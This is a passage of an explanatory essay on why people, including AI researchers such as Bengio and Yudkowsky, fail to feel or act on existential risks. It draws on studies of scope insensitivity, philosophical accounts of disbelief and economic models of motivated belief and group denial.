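Yoshua Bengio gives a detailed account of understanding a danger without feeling it in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, helped develop deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. He began his research career in 1986, and for most of it he saw his work as a pure pursuit of knowledge with little connection to society. As companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he thought more about its effects, including its harms. He worked on uses in medicine and climate change, worried about discrimination, and helped produce a declaration on responsible AI.

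Bengio read and evaluated AI researcher Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves if the machines' goals don't match human intentions. Bengio says he understood this intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He still believed AI research was on a good course, given a few adjustments such as a ban on autonomous weapons. He continued to feel good about his own work, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe.

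He also had ordinary reasons not to worry much, which many of his colleagues shared. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem like a threat. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before then. And if human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He was glad that some people studied the problem, but didn't think he needed to.

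When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then showed clear progress at deliberate reasoning. Bengio had thought this would require new ideas, but GPT-4 probably differed from earlier systems mainly in scale. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply what was still missing. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Over the winter and spring of 2023, he became steadily more worried. He signed a public letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent reliably controllable.

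His estimate and his feelings changed at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. If his only mistake was about the timing, his earlier calm was a reasonable response to the evidence he had and doesn't count as neglect. Many people who had never ignored the danger also revised their forecasts that winter.

But the distant date doesn't fully explain the neglect. A disaster a hundred years away would kill as many people as the same disaster ten years away. Bengio was also working to bring human-level AI closer, so he had a reason to ask what would happen if he succeeded. He says it never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous. He now calls himself short-sighted for ignoring the harmful uses of his research, and thinks he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

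Bengio's explanation is largely about self-image. Most people want to think of themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, and this gives them the energy to continue. It is painful to think they may have contributed to something very destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. The BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so. He had told the BBC that the situation is emotionally challenging for people who have built their identity around doing something useful for humanity.

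This sounds more like flinching and attachment to one's work than like a danger that never seemed real. Both explanations could be true, since Bengio might have felt nothing about extinction while avoiding a painful question about his career. But he wrote the essay in mid-2023, when the danger had become vivid to him, and he may have attributed some of his new pain to his earlier self. He writes that the possibilities are horrible to think about, that he often thinks of his 20-month-old grandchild, and that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away. That fits Yudkowsky's remark about real fears. Bengio describes the urge to avoid thinking about catastrophe most clearly in the period after he had started to believe in it.

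### Disasters that seem "not allowed"

Yudkowsky traced his own mistake to a feeling that everything would be all right in the end. He had never stated it as a belief, so he had never examined it. In a companion essay, *Beyond the Reach of God*, he argues that many people who don't believe in God still think as if some disasters were not allowed.

He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and remembers believing as a young child that God would leave people to fetch their own lemonade but would step in to prevent anything sufficiently awful. A child takes for granted that there is a limit to how bad things can get, though adults may argue about where it is. He thinks some atheists still assume this limit exists, but trust democracy, technology or the general progress of history to enforce it instead of God. They accept that these can cause harm, but not that they could lead to anything really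 terrible without some compensating good.

Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to bring out the assumption. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and a large enough grid could in principle contain thinking beings. If someone ran the program on a computer, a watching God could interfere with the machine. But what the rules imply from a given starting pattern is a question of mathematics, and not even God can change the answer. The rules include nothing about fairness. If they imply that a tyrant tortures innocent people and dies happy, that is what happens in the mathematical world. Yudkowsky argues that the real universe is like this, because the laws of physics don't rule out outcomes for being too horrible.

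He adds a test for readers. If they cannot picture even one universe in which the laws of physics lead to a particular disaster, they "aren't yet ready to argue probabilities". To apply this test to human extinction, a person would imagine a world with no hidden protector, follow events step by step to the last death, and notice whether they keep inserting a rescue that nothing in the story has caused.

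We can learn very little about how likely a disaster is from being able to picture it. A fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row without breaking any law of nature, but the chance of that is about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Likewise, a person can picture human extinction clearly and still have good reason to think it very unlikely.

The test can, however, expose a credence of exactly zero. Someone who starts at zero will stay there whatever they learn, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Suppose that another person starts at 0.1% and then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't:

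0.001 ÷ 0.999 × 50 ≈ 0.05

This is equivalent to odds of about 1 to 20, or a credence of just under 5%. The argument is useful to people who have treated a disaster as impossible without realizing it, but it gives everyone else no reason to change their estimate.

The essay's rhetorical question about who would prevent a disaster also has a good answer in some cases. The laws of physics prevented the first atomic bomb from igniting the atmosphere. Institutions can prevent disasters too, though less reliably, and a person who trusts them because of their record isn't relying on God. Yudkowsky's main example is disputable for a similar reason. He thinks people who say the Second World War would have happened without Hitler can't bear the idea that so many deaths depended on one man's conception, but some of them may just think German politics after 1918 made a war likely.

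Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll found in 1978 that people who had pictured a particular candidate winning the 1976 presidential election then thought that result more likely, although picturing it had given them no evidence. Someone who passes Yudkowsky's test by rehearsing the end of the world in detail could easily overestimate its probability.

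### Numbers too large to feel

Even people who fully accept that a disaster is possible may not respond to its size. Scope insensitivity means that concern grows far more slowly than the number of lives or the amount of value at stake. The best-known example is a study of migrating waterfowl, which sometimes land in ponds of waste oil and die. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992, *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*) asked shoppers how much their households would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with wire nets. Each shopper read that the nets would save either 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

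| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's birds, as described to shoppers | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

When a survey asked what people would pay to save birds from oil, a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average answer by only $8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps people pictured a single oil-soaked bird, however many were at stake. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch suggested that people in such surveys are buying the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, which a small cause can provide about as well as a large one.

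Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled some 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The government was likely to use surveys of this kind to put a price on the damage, so Exxon stood to gain if they looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, an economist on the research team, later wrote that the company hadn't influenced the choice of topics or how the team worked. William Desvousges recalled expecting the survey to pass what he thought was a simple test.

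The strongest critic is the economist Richard Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*. He objects that people filling in a form at a shopping mall give the questions little attention, and that a few enormous answers distorted the averages. When he removed the extreme answers, payments did increase with the share of birds saved, from a base of about $47 by about $8.50 per percentage point. He also lists more than 30 surveys, on subjects such as road deaths, drinking water and spotted owls, in which separate groups valued a larger and a smaller version of something and paid significantly more for the larger one.

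Carson's evidence refutes the claim that people never respond to size. But he tested whether people pay more for a larger amount, and says the test doesn't establish how much more they should pay. In his reanalysis, people would pay less than $20 extra to save a hundred times as many birds. That is still scope insensitivity as defined here, though it isn't necessarily a mistake. A household has a limited budget and might reasonably care most about whether the species is in danger. The shoppers had read that even the largest number was about 2% of the region's birds, so they could have concluded that the species was safe in every case.

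Doubts that a plan will work can also hide people's concern. In one survey on Carson's list, people valued saving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they didn't believe anyone could save them all. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. At first, the amounts differed clearly only between a very large spill and a small one. They became more sensitive to size after Faria Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for factors including how likely people thought the plan was to succeed. Someone who offers little money to prevent human extinction may likewise think the money would achieve nothing.

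Boyle points out that each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number. People in a shop can compare a small bag of rice with a large one, but these shoppers had no plan to save more or fewer birds to compare theirs with. Most people who hear about an existential risk also hear about it alone, without a smaller disaster to compare it with.

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median answer was 100,000. People wanted the same money to save about eleven times as many lives, as if each life mattered less when more people were at risk.

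Slovic compares this to the way we perceive brightness. One candle transforms a dark room, but nobody notices one more among a thousand. As an illustration, suppose that the strength of a person's feeling is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths, so that each extra zero adds the same amount:

| Deaths | Strength of feeling |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 60 million | 7.8 |
| 6.4 billion | 9.8 |
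| 8 billion | 9.9 |

On this scale, the death of everyone alive feels only 3.3 times as bad as the death of a thousand people and about a quarter worse than the Second World War, which killed roughly 60 million. Nobody has shown that feelings follow this exact curve.

Some findings suggest that concern can even fall as numbers rise. In 2007 Slovic and two colleagues found that people gave an average of $2.38 to help a hungry girl named Rokia after seeing her picture, but $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* recounts a finding by Bhatia and colleagues that news articles and social media posts expressed more fear and anger when they mentioned fewer deaths. However, small death tolls may more often come from crimes, where there is someone to be angry with. A 2023 attempt to repeat the Rokia experiment with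 about 1,000 people did not find the effect. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, people reported no more distress about one person than about a group, though they saw neutral faces and felt little distress about either. It is safer to say that feelings level off as numbers rise than that they decline.

Slovic often calls this levelling off "psychic numbing". The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton had earlier used the phrase for survivors of Hiroshima who shut down their feelings because they couldn't have coped otherwise. Slovic's participants were reading about strangers on a form and had nothing to protect themselves from. Most people's calm about extinction fits Slovic's sense of the phrase better than Lifton's.

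### How people judge extinction

Yudkowsky thinks the prospect of extinction changes how people think, as well as exceeding their capacity for feeling. The largest disasters in recorded history killed tens of millions of people. When people consider a much bigger disaster, he suggests, they enter a "separate magisterium", a different mode of thinking that belongs to myths, novels and films. People who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They would be outraged by a proposal to destroy Paris, but they calmly discuss extinction, which would include the destruction of Paris and the deaths of their own families. He thinks this happens because people react to the description of an event rather than to everything it would involve. He presents this as his own observation, and in 2008 he noted that there was no experimental research on the psychology of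 existential risk.

Recent evidence suggests that few people welcome extinction. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United States and China whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Between 66% and 70% said bad, and only 7% to 9% said good. The rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said neither. They may be in the separate mode of thinking that Yudkowsky describes, or hold an unusual moral view.

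*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapted Parfit's question about peace and the two nuclear wars to test how much worse people think extinction would be than other catastrophes. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. People who chose the difference between 80% and 100% were treating extinction as uniquely bad.

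Different groups answered different versions of the question. One version replaced people with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe but not from extinction. The last group read about a very long future without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless it went extinct. The table gives the percentage of each group who treated extinction as uniquely bad.

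| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The team replicated the study with American and student samples and found most of the same pattern, except that sterility made no statistically significant difference among Americans.

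Scope insensitivity doesn't explain the answers to the basic version. Of 8 billion people, the smaller catastrophe would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill only another 1.6 billion. Anyone who correctly counts the deaths and nothing else will say the first difference is greater. The participants don't seem to have been numb either. Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they concentrate on the immediate deaths and forget the future. They cite the answers about zebras as support, since people care less about individual zebras and so find it easier to think about the species.

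The reminder is the most important result for understanding neglect, because it told people almost nothing they didn't already know. If it changed their answers, many of them must have overlooked the future. But the reminder told them in bold type what to consider, and some may have given the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. The version with a very good future changes the facts, so it shows that people care how good the future will be, not that they had overlooked it.

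The comparison excluded participants who didn't rank the outcomes as expected, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the basic version. Including them doesn't change the conclusion much, since the share of all the students who treated extinction as uniquely bad still rises from 24% in the basic version to 65% in the version with a very good future. The high figures for people who put existential risk first are less informative than they look, because Schubert and colleagues recruited these people through a newsletter and online groups where Parfit's argument is familiar, and they may have learned the answer there.

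Half of the British participants and most of the Americans still didn't consider extinction uniquely bad after the reminder. They may not have a blind spot, because someone who thinks that adding a happy person doesn't make the world better can ignore the unborn without neglecting anything. In a separate survey, Americans were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad, which weakly suggests that reflection favours Parfit's view.

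Coleman and colleagues come closer to measuring whether people can agree that a danger is serious without being moved by it. The median American in their surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. At 5%, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million lives. In one American survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and above transport and car crashes.

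When asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve top priority, Americans gave a median of 30%. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them the same question about a risk to a city of a million, which made the scale of extinction easier to see. That group's median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. Yet the two groups gave extinction almost the same priority when they had to divide limited resources. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change people's priorities either.

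People's priorities don't seem to depend much on what they say they believe, but this may be because they think present suffering has a stronger claim, or that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. The probabilities they state may also mean less than they seem to. After a short training in arithmetic, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who hadn't received it, although the training had nothing to do with how likely extinction is. Someone whose estimate would change that much after a short lesson may not have a settled belief that their feelings fail to match.

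### Three philosophical accounts

In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), the German philosopher Günther Anders argued that technology had outgrown human imagination. He called the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine "Promethean", after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. Ordinary utopians can't build the world they imagine, and he argued that people in the nuclear age have the opposite problem because they can't imagine the effects of what they have built. A crew can kill a hundred thousand people with one bomb, but nobody can mourn that many. He suggested that an event can be too large to provoke a reaction, just as a sound can be too faint to hear.

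Anders's idea resembles Slovic's, except that Anders blamed a historical change. He thought our feelings were adequate when people could do only as much harm as they could see. This explains why decent people can build terrible weapons, but not why the danger from asteroids, which nobody makes, is just as hard to feel. It also doesn't easily explain why Bengio's feelings changed in a few months, when his powers of imagination presumably hadn't.

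In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, roughly "For an enlightened doomsaying"), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that the main obstacle is disbelief, rather than the size of the danger. He says people often have all the knowledge they need about a coming catastrophe but don't believe what they know. He draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson's memory of the outbreak of the First World War. Before August 1914, war with Germany had seemed to Bergson both probable and impossible. Once it was declared, it seemed almost ordinary, as if it had been there all along. Dupuy concludes that a catastrophe doesn't become believable until it happens, which is too late to prevent it. The young Yudkowsky, who accepted the arguments about nanotechnology but still felt that the future was safe, fits this description well.

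Dupuy's phrase is puzzling if we take it literally, because most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. He seems to mean a stronger kind of belief, one that guides what a person does. But then saying that people don't believe what they know is close to saying that they don't act on it, which doesn't explain why they don't. The phrase also fits disasters that are sure to happen better than uncertain ones. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance doesn't know that it is coming, and shouldn't live as if it were.

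In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the American philosopher Tamar Gendler offers a mechanism. She describes visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon. They believe the glass will hold them, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they tremble and want to get off. She calls the source of the trembling an "alief", an automatic cluster of impression, feeling and impulse that a person's surroundings set off. Aliefs come from habit and experience, and they don't go away when the person learns better.

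For existential risk, the conflict would be reversed. The person believes there is danger, but the familiar street and the ordinary working day keep triggering an alief of safety. This would explain why Russell's arguments left Bengio unmoved in 2019, and why talking to ChatGPT, which used language fluently, may have affected him more. But those conversations also gave him new evidence about how soon human-level AI might arrive, so we can't attribute the change to alief alone.

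Critics doubt that aliefs exist as a separate kind of mental state. Gregory Currie and Anna Ichino argue that ordinary perceptions, feelings and imaginings already explain Gendler's examples. Eric Mandelbaum argues that if an alief represents the world in enough detail to explain behaviour, it is hard to distinguish from a belief. On his view, the visitor on the walkway has two conflicting beliefs, as might someone who says humanity could die out but feels sure it won't.

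Gendler's idea still helps distinguish two kinds of calm. Yudkowsky describes a positive sense that all would be well, which persisted through one piece of bad news after another. Someone who has rarely thought about extinction may have no such confidence, and may feel nothing because their experience has never connected the word to a feeling.

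## What a comforting belief costs its holder

Some economists treat self-deception as a trade-off between the comfort a belief brings and the harm it may do the believer. A builder who tells himself that his site is safe sleeps better, but he may be injured if the belief leads him to work without a helmet. On this view, we would expect people to deceive themselves most when the comfort is large and a mistake does them little harm. That would make existential risk an easy subject for self-deception, because a mistaken belief about it rarely harms the believer in daily life.

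### Workers in dangerous jobs

In 1982 the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model in which people care directly about what they believe. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?*, think it was probably the first such model. Akerlof and Dickens wrote that "persons have some control over their beliefs". People can talk themselves into a belief or choose sources likely to confirm it.

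Akerlof and Dickens applied this to workers in hazardous industries. As FEE's *Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (1996) recounts, higher wages attract people to dangerous jobs. They then find it unpleasant to think that they risk injury every day for money, so they come to believe that the work is fairly safe. As a result, they may not buy safety equipment that is well worth its price. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a possible case for safety laws. The workers in their model foresee when they take the job that they will later play down its dangers.

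The COVID-19 pandemic provided a real case with some of the same features. In *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024) studied people working from home whose return date had been set by others. The sample was more than 3,800 people, according to the University of Michigan School of Information. People due back soon were more optimistic about the added risk of infection at work, and more pessimistic about the risk of staying at home, than those due back later. The difference was larger among people who were more likely to become severely ill. Employers who reopened early may have had safer workplaces, but that wouldn't easily explain why the difference was larger among more vulnerable people.

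If optimism grows as a danger approaches, a catastrophe thirty years away should produce little optimism. But a comforting belief about a distant danger comforts its holder for longer. The pandemic study suggests that the nearness of the danger matters more than how long the comfort lasts, at least over weeks or months.

### Why a small distortion is nearly free

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) turned the idea into a general theory. It starts from anticipatory utility, the well-being people get from their feelings about what is to come. The theory defines the best belief as the one that gives a person the highest average well-being over a lifetime, counting both those feelings and what eventually happens. People also have to act on their beliefs, so nobody can enjoy expecting to be rich next year while saving as if they expected to be poor.

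Brunnermeier and Parker don't think people work this out consciously. They suggest that people start out too optimistic about a problem and think harder when a mistake would have serious consequences. An academic may assume that a paper will be easy to write, and question that assumption only when asked to present it next week.

A simple model shows how the trade-off works. Suppose that the true probability of a disaster is p and that a person believes it is q. Dread costs the person D × q, so it grows in proportion to the believed probability. Acting on a wrong belief costs k(p − q)²/2, where k measures how much mistakes matter to that person. The total cost is

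Dq + k(p − q)²/2

Raising q slightly adds D to the cost for each unit of belief and saves k(p − q). The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

q = p − D/k

If this comes out below zero, the best belief is zero, because a probability can't be negative.

If the true probability is 10%, the dread is D = 0.02 and k = 1, the best belief is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The table shows the costs of several beliefs, in ten-thousandths of a unit.

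| Believed probability | Dread | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 9% | 18 | 0.5 | 18.5 |
| 8% | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| 6% | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

When the belief is lowered by one percentage point, the reduction in dread is four times the added harm from mistakes, and when it is lowered by a tenth of a point, the reduction is forty times the added harm. A slightly lowered belief therefore gives some comfort with almost no added harm, while complete denial adds far more harm than the dread it removes.

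The harm from a distorted belief rises with the square of the distortion, because slightly wrong beliefs change only close decisions. Suppose a person faces many possible precautions, each worth taking if the danger is above its own threshold. Someone who believes the danger is 8% instead of 10% wrongly skips only the precautions with thresholds between 8% and 10%, which were barely worth taking. Doubling the distortion doubles both the number of mistakes and the average harm from each.

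When mistakes matter less, denial does its holder less harm. If k falls to 0.25, the best belief is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, and at k = 0.2 or below, it is zero. In Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, people can also believe that a possible event is impossible, and later evidence can't correct that belief.

A pessimistic belief about the world can be more comforting than an optimistic one. In one of Brunnermeier and Parker's examples, identical people trade an asset that has a 75% chance of doing well. About 78% of them believe the chance is 82% and buy it, while the rest believe it is 38% and bet against it. Nobody believes the true figure, and each side enjoys expecting to win. Likewise, someone who has spent years warning of a disaster may find a high estimate of its probability more comforting than a low one.

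### A danger that one person can't change

Suppose that a disaster has a 10% chance of killing all million inhabitants of an island. If everyone pays £10 for protection, the chance falls to 5%, and each payment contributes equally. One payment then lowers the risk by

0.05 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 in 20 million

An islander who believes the risk is zero and keeps the £10 gives up a 1-in-20-million increase in their own chance of survival. In the model, k is close to zero and denial does them almost no harm. But that £10 would have saved 0.05 lives in expectation across the island, or one life for every £200. If all the islanders keep their money, the expected loss is 50,000 lives.

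This result can occur without denial. A selfish islander with accurate beliefs would probably keep the £10 too, since it buys so little personal safety. Denial does harm when it stops people from paying for the sake of others, or from voting for a law that would make everyone pay.

Caring more about other people doesn't necessarily make someone's beliefs more accurate. A person who cares twice as much about the islanders may feel twice the dread and suffer twice as much from a mistake that harms them. If D and k both double, D/k stays the same, and so does the best belief.

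Real influence over the risk should help more. A minister who decides whether the island builds its defences might have a k of 10, which would give a best belief of 9.8%. But influence can also add dread. Someone whose own work might cause the disaster has to fear guilt and a wasted career as well as death, as Bengio did. If moving from a minor post to a powerful one raises k from 0.25 to 1 but raises D from 0.02 to 0.10, the best belief falls from 2% to zero. The consequences of a mistake also have to reach the person who makes it. An executive who collects a bonus this year and expects any disaster to come after retirement may have great influence but a small k.

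People may also respond to a frightening estimate by deciding that nothing they do will help. *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes et al., 2022) found that the more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to take precautions. Someone who expects to catch it anyway has little reason to wear a mask. Similarly, telling people that extinction is very likely could make them feel less able to prevent it, so that ignoring the danger seems to make less difference.

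### How denial can spread

One person's denial can give others a reason to deny the same danger. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a group whose members work on a shared project and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each member can accept it and stop, or ignore it and carry on.

Whether denial spreads through a group depends on how it affects the other members. If players on a sports team ignore poor odds and keep trying hard, they help their teammates. This makes the truth less unpleasant, so each player has less reason to avoid it. But if the staff of a bank ignore warnings and keep buying bad mortgages, they deepen the losses their colleagues will share. An employee who faces the facts must then accept both that the market is falling and that the bank is making its position worse. That truth is more painful, so the employee has more reason to avoid it. Bénabou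 calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". It can happen even if nobody copies or fears their colleagues, or takes their calm as evidence of safety.

The worked model can show the same effect if p is the chance that a new technology is dangerous at all. Other people's precautions would probably contain a dangerous technology. Without those precautions, it would probably kill everyone, so believing it is dangerous becomes more frightening. If this raises D from 0.02 to 0.05, a person with k = 1 lowers their belief that the technology is dangerous from 8% to 5%.

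For both realism and denial to be able to sustain themselves in the same group, Bénabou's model requires that

chance of bad news × gap between the good and bad outcomes < share of each person's fate that depends on others × loss from carrying on after bad news

Suppose a project is worth 10 to each member if all is well and −10 if it isn't, with a 20% chance of bad news. The left side of the condition is then 0.2 × 20 = 4. If 90% of each person's fate depends on others, the right side is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the condition holds. If only 30% does, the right side is 3, and the condition fails. The members must also care moderately about comfort, because they will all face the facts if they care too little and all deny them if they care too much.

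Bénabou expects the worst delusions in ventures that usually bring good returns but carry a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. He mentions global warming as a problem that ties people's fates together in this way. Dangerous technologies fit too, since nobody can escape extinction by moving. The model applies less well to a danger that nobody can affect, because other people's denial then makes no difference.

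Worse news doesn't reliably end denial. It increases the harm people do to themselves by carrying on as before, which helps a realistic group stay realistic. But it also increases the harm that other people's denial does to them. When people's fates are closely linked, this second effect can make denial easier to sustain, and a group that had been facing the facts may stop. Workers tend to adopt their manager's realism or denial, because a manager's mistakes can put them out of work, while one worker's mistakes barely affect the manager.

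A group in denial will resist anyone who brings the bad news up again, even though its members would have been better off agreeing beforehand to protect dissenters. Denial also hurts them in good times, because people who know that their group ignores bad news can't fully trust good news. Bénabou calculates that, when carrying on after bad news does harm, denial lowers the group's average well-being even after counting the comfort it brings. This result depends on members knowing that they tend to deny bad news. If they don't know, they might gain on average.

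Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis fits the model. Bénabou cited Cheng and colleagues' finding that managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the boom than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. They seem to have believed in the boom, since they risked their own money on it, but their reasons may have been ordinary ones, such as years of rising prices. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market.

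### Do people really weigh comfort against cost?

If people adjusted their beliefs as finely as they do in the worked model, they would deceive themselves less when accuracy pays more. But Engelmann and colleagues found that bonuses up to 200 times larger mostly made no difference. If k consisted only of the bonus, multiplying it by 200 would have cut a distortion of eight percentage points to 0.04 percentage points.

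A defender of the theory can reply that k has another part, the mental strain of believing something against the evidence. Engelmann and colleagues' original model, which has the same form as the one above, includes this strain and makes it greater when the evidence is clear. If the strain far outweighs the bonus, raising the bonus will hardly matter. This reply fits their finding that people deceived themselves less about clear patterns. But it makes the practical consequences of a mistake almost irrelevant, and those consequences were the reason for expecting powerless people to deny a shared danger.

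If the theory is right, people should also deceive themselves more when they have more to dread. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger losses raised people's anxiety by only about a fifth, and the bias grew by roughly the same proportion. An increase that small could be chance, or it could be the effect the theory predicts. In the pandemic study, more vulnerable people showed larger differences in optimism, which favours the second explanation.

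Other evidence on whether higher stakes make people more accurate is mixed. Engelmann and colleagues cite one experiment in which payments of up to $50 did not eliminate football fans' optimism, and another in which payment reduced self-serving errors of memory. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that weather forecasters and people who set betting odds give very accurate probabilities, and doubt that practice is the reason. But these professionals also have good data, so their accuracy may come from clearer evidence rather than higher stakes.

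Evidence from the pandemic also fits the theory poorly. Akesson and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated how dangerous and infectious the virus was, compared with experts, whereas in the worked model dread lowers estimates. Perhaps alarming news had convinced people that the danger was even greater, and dread then lowered their estimates somewhat. But we can't observe what they would have believed without the dread, so the theory could explain any estimate this way, which makes it hard to test outside the laboratory.

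Anticipatory feelings don't fully explain why people avoid information either. Eliaz and Spiegler consider a patient who wants accurate tests when she is almost sure she is healthy, but avoids them when she is almost sure she is ill. Her choices are inconsistent if she updates honestly on whatever she learns and cares only about the belief she ends up with. While she feels healthy, she prefers a test that would settle the matter to one that might leave her thinking she is probably ill. She must therefore prefer finding out for certain to thinking she is probably ill, yet when she does think so, she refuses the accurate test. Eliaz and Spiegler favour dropping the assumption of honest updating. If they are right, people who avoid bad news probably also distort the news that reaches them.

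These experiments support the idea that comfort can distort beliefs, and that vague evidence makes this easier. They give much less support to the idea that people finely balance comfort against the practical harm of a false belief. So we shouldn't assume that someone with power over an existential risk will see it accurately just because so much depends on their being right. In the experiments, higher stakes helped mainly when they led people to collect better evidence. Unlike most citizens, a minister can order an inquiry, but it will help only if it makes the evidence clearer.

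A modified form of Bénabou's theory may still be right. Even if people pay little attention to how much a mistake would harm them, other people's denial can make the truth more frightening. Whether denial then spreads depends on whether people distort their beliefs more when they feel more dread, which Engelmann and colleagues' results don't establish.

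## Why plans survive the loss of their reasons

People can discover that a belief was wrong and still keep the plans they built on it. Yudkowsky did so for about four years. By about 1998 he had recognised that technology could end humanity and had worked out why he might have missed it. Yet he kept trying to build AI at full speed until late 2002, when he concluded that he had to stop.

### One plan, several reasons

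Yudkowsky's first reason for hurrying was moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the argument he made in 1997, though he warns that he doesn't trust his memory of it. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so we can ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, we need a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any human) to find it, because people have failed to agree on it for thousands of years.

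He also used this argument to dismiss warnings. He reasoned that if a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, then either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case there was no reason to hold back. He had assumed, without noticing, that whatever compelled a superintelligence to act would also be good by human standards.

The danger from nanotechnology then gave him his second reason, that AI had to arrive first. This held only if AI itself was safe.

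By 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky was studying how to give an AI good values, a project he called Friendly AI. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* he says that in 2001 he still regarded this project as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to be meaningless. By then he no longer assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, couldn't be dangerous, and he dropped a 1999 idea for a huge open-source project built on self-modifying programs. But he still wanted to start writing code as soon as his institute had the money, and he still thought researchers should share everything they learned.

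Instead of reviewing these plans, he went back over his old arguments that governments can't sensibly ban or control new technology. He still considers those arguments largely correct, but they were about whether a ban would work, and he needed to know whether he was ready to build an AI.

In late 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky saw what his 1997 designs would have done and realised that he "hadn't been updating" for six years, as he writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He kept the goal of building AI, but accepted that he didn't yet know how to do it and would have to find out before writing any code.

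### Why nothing forced a review

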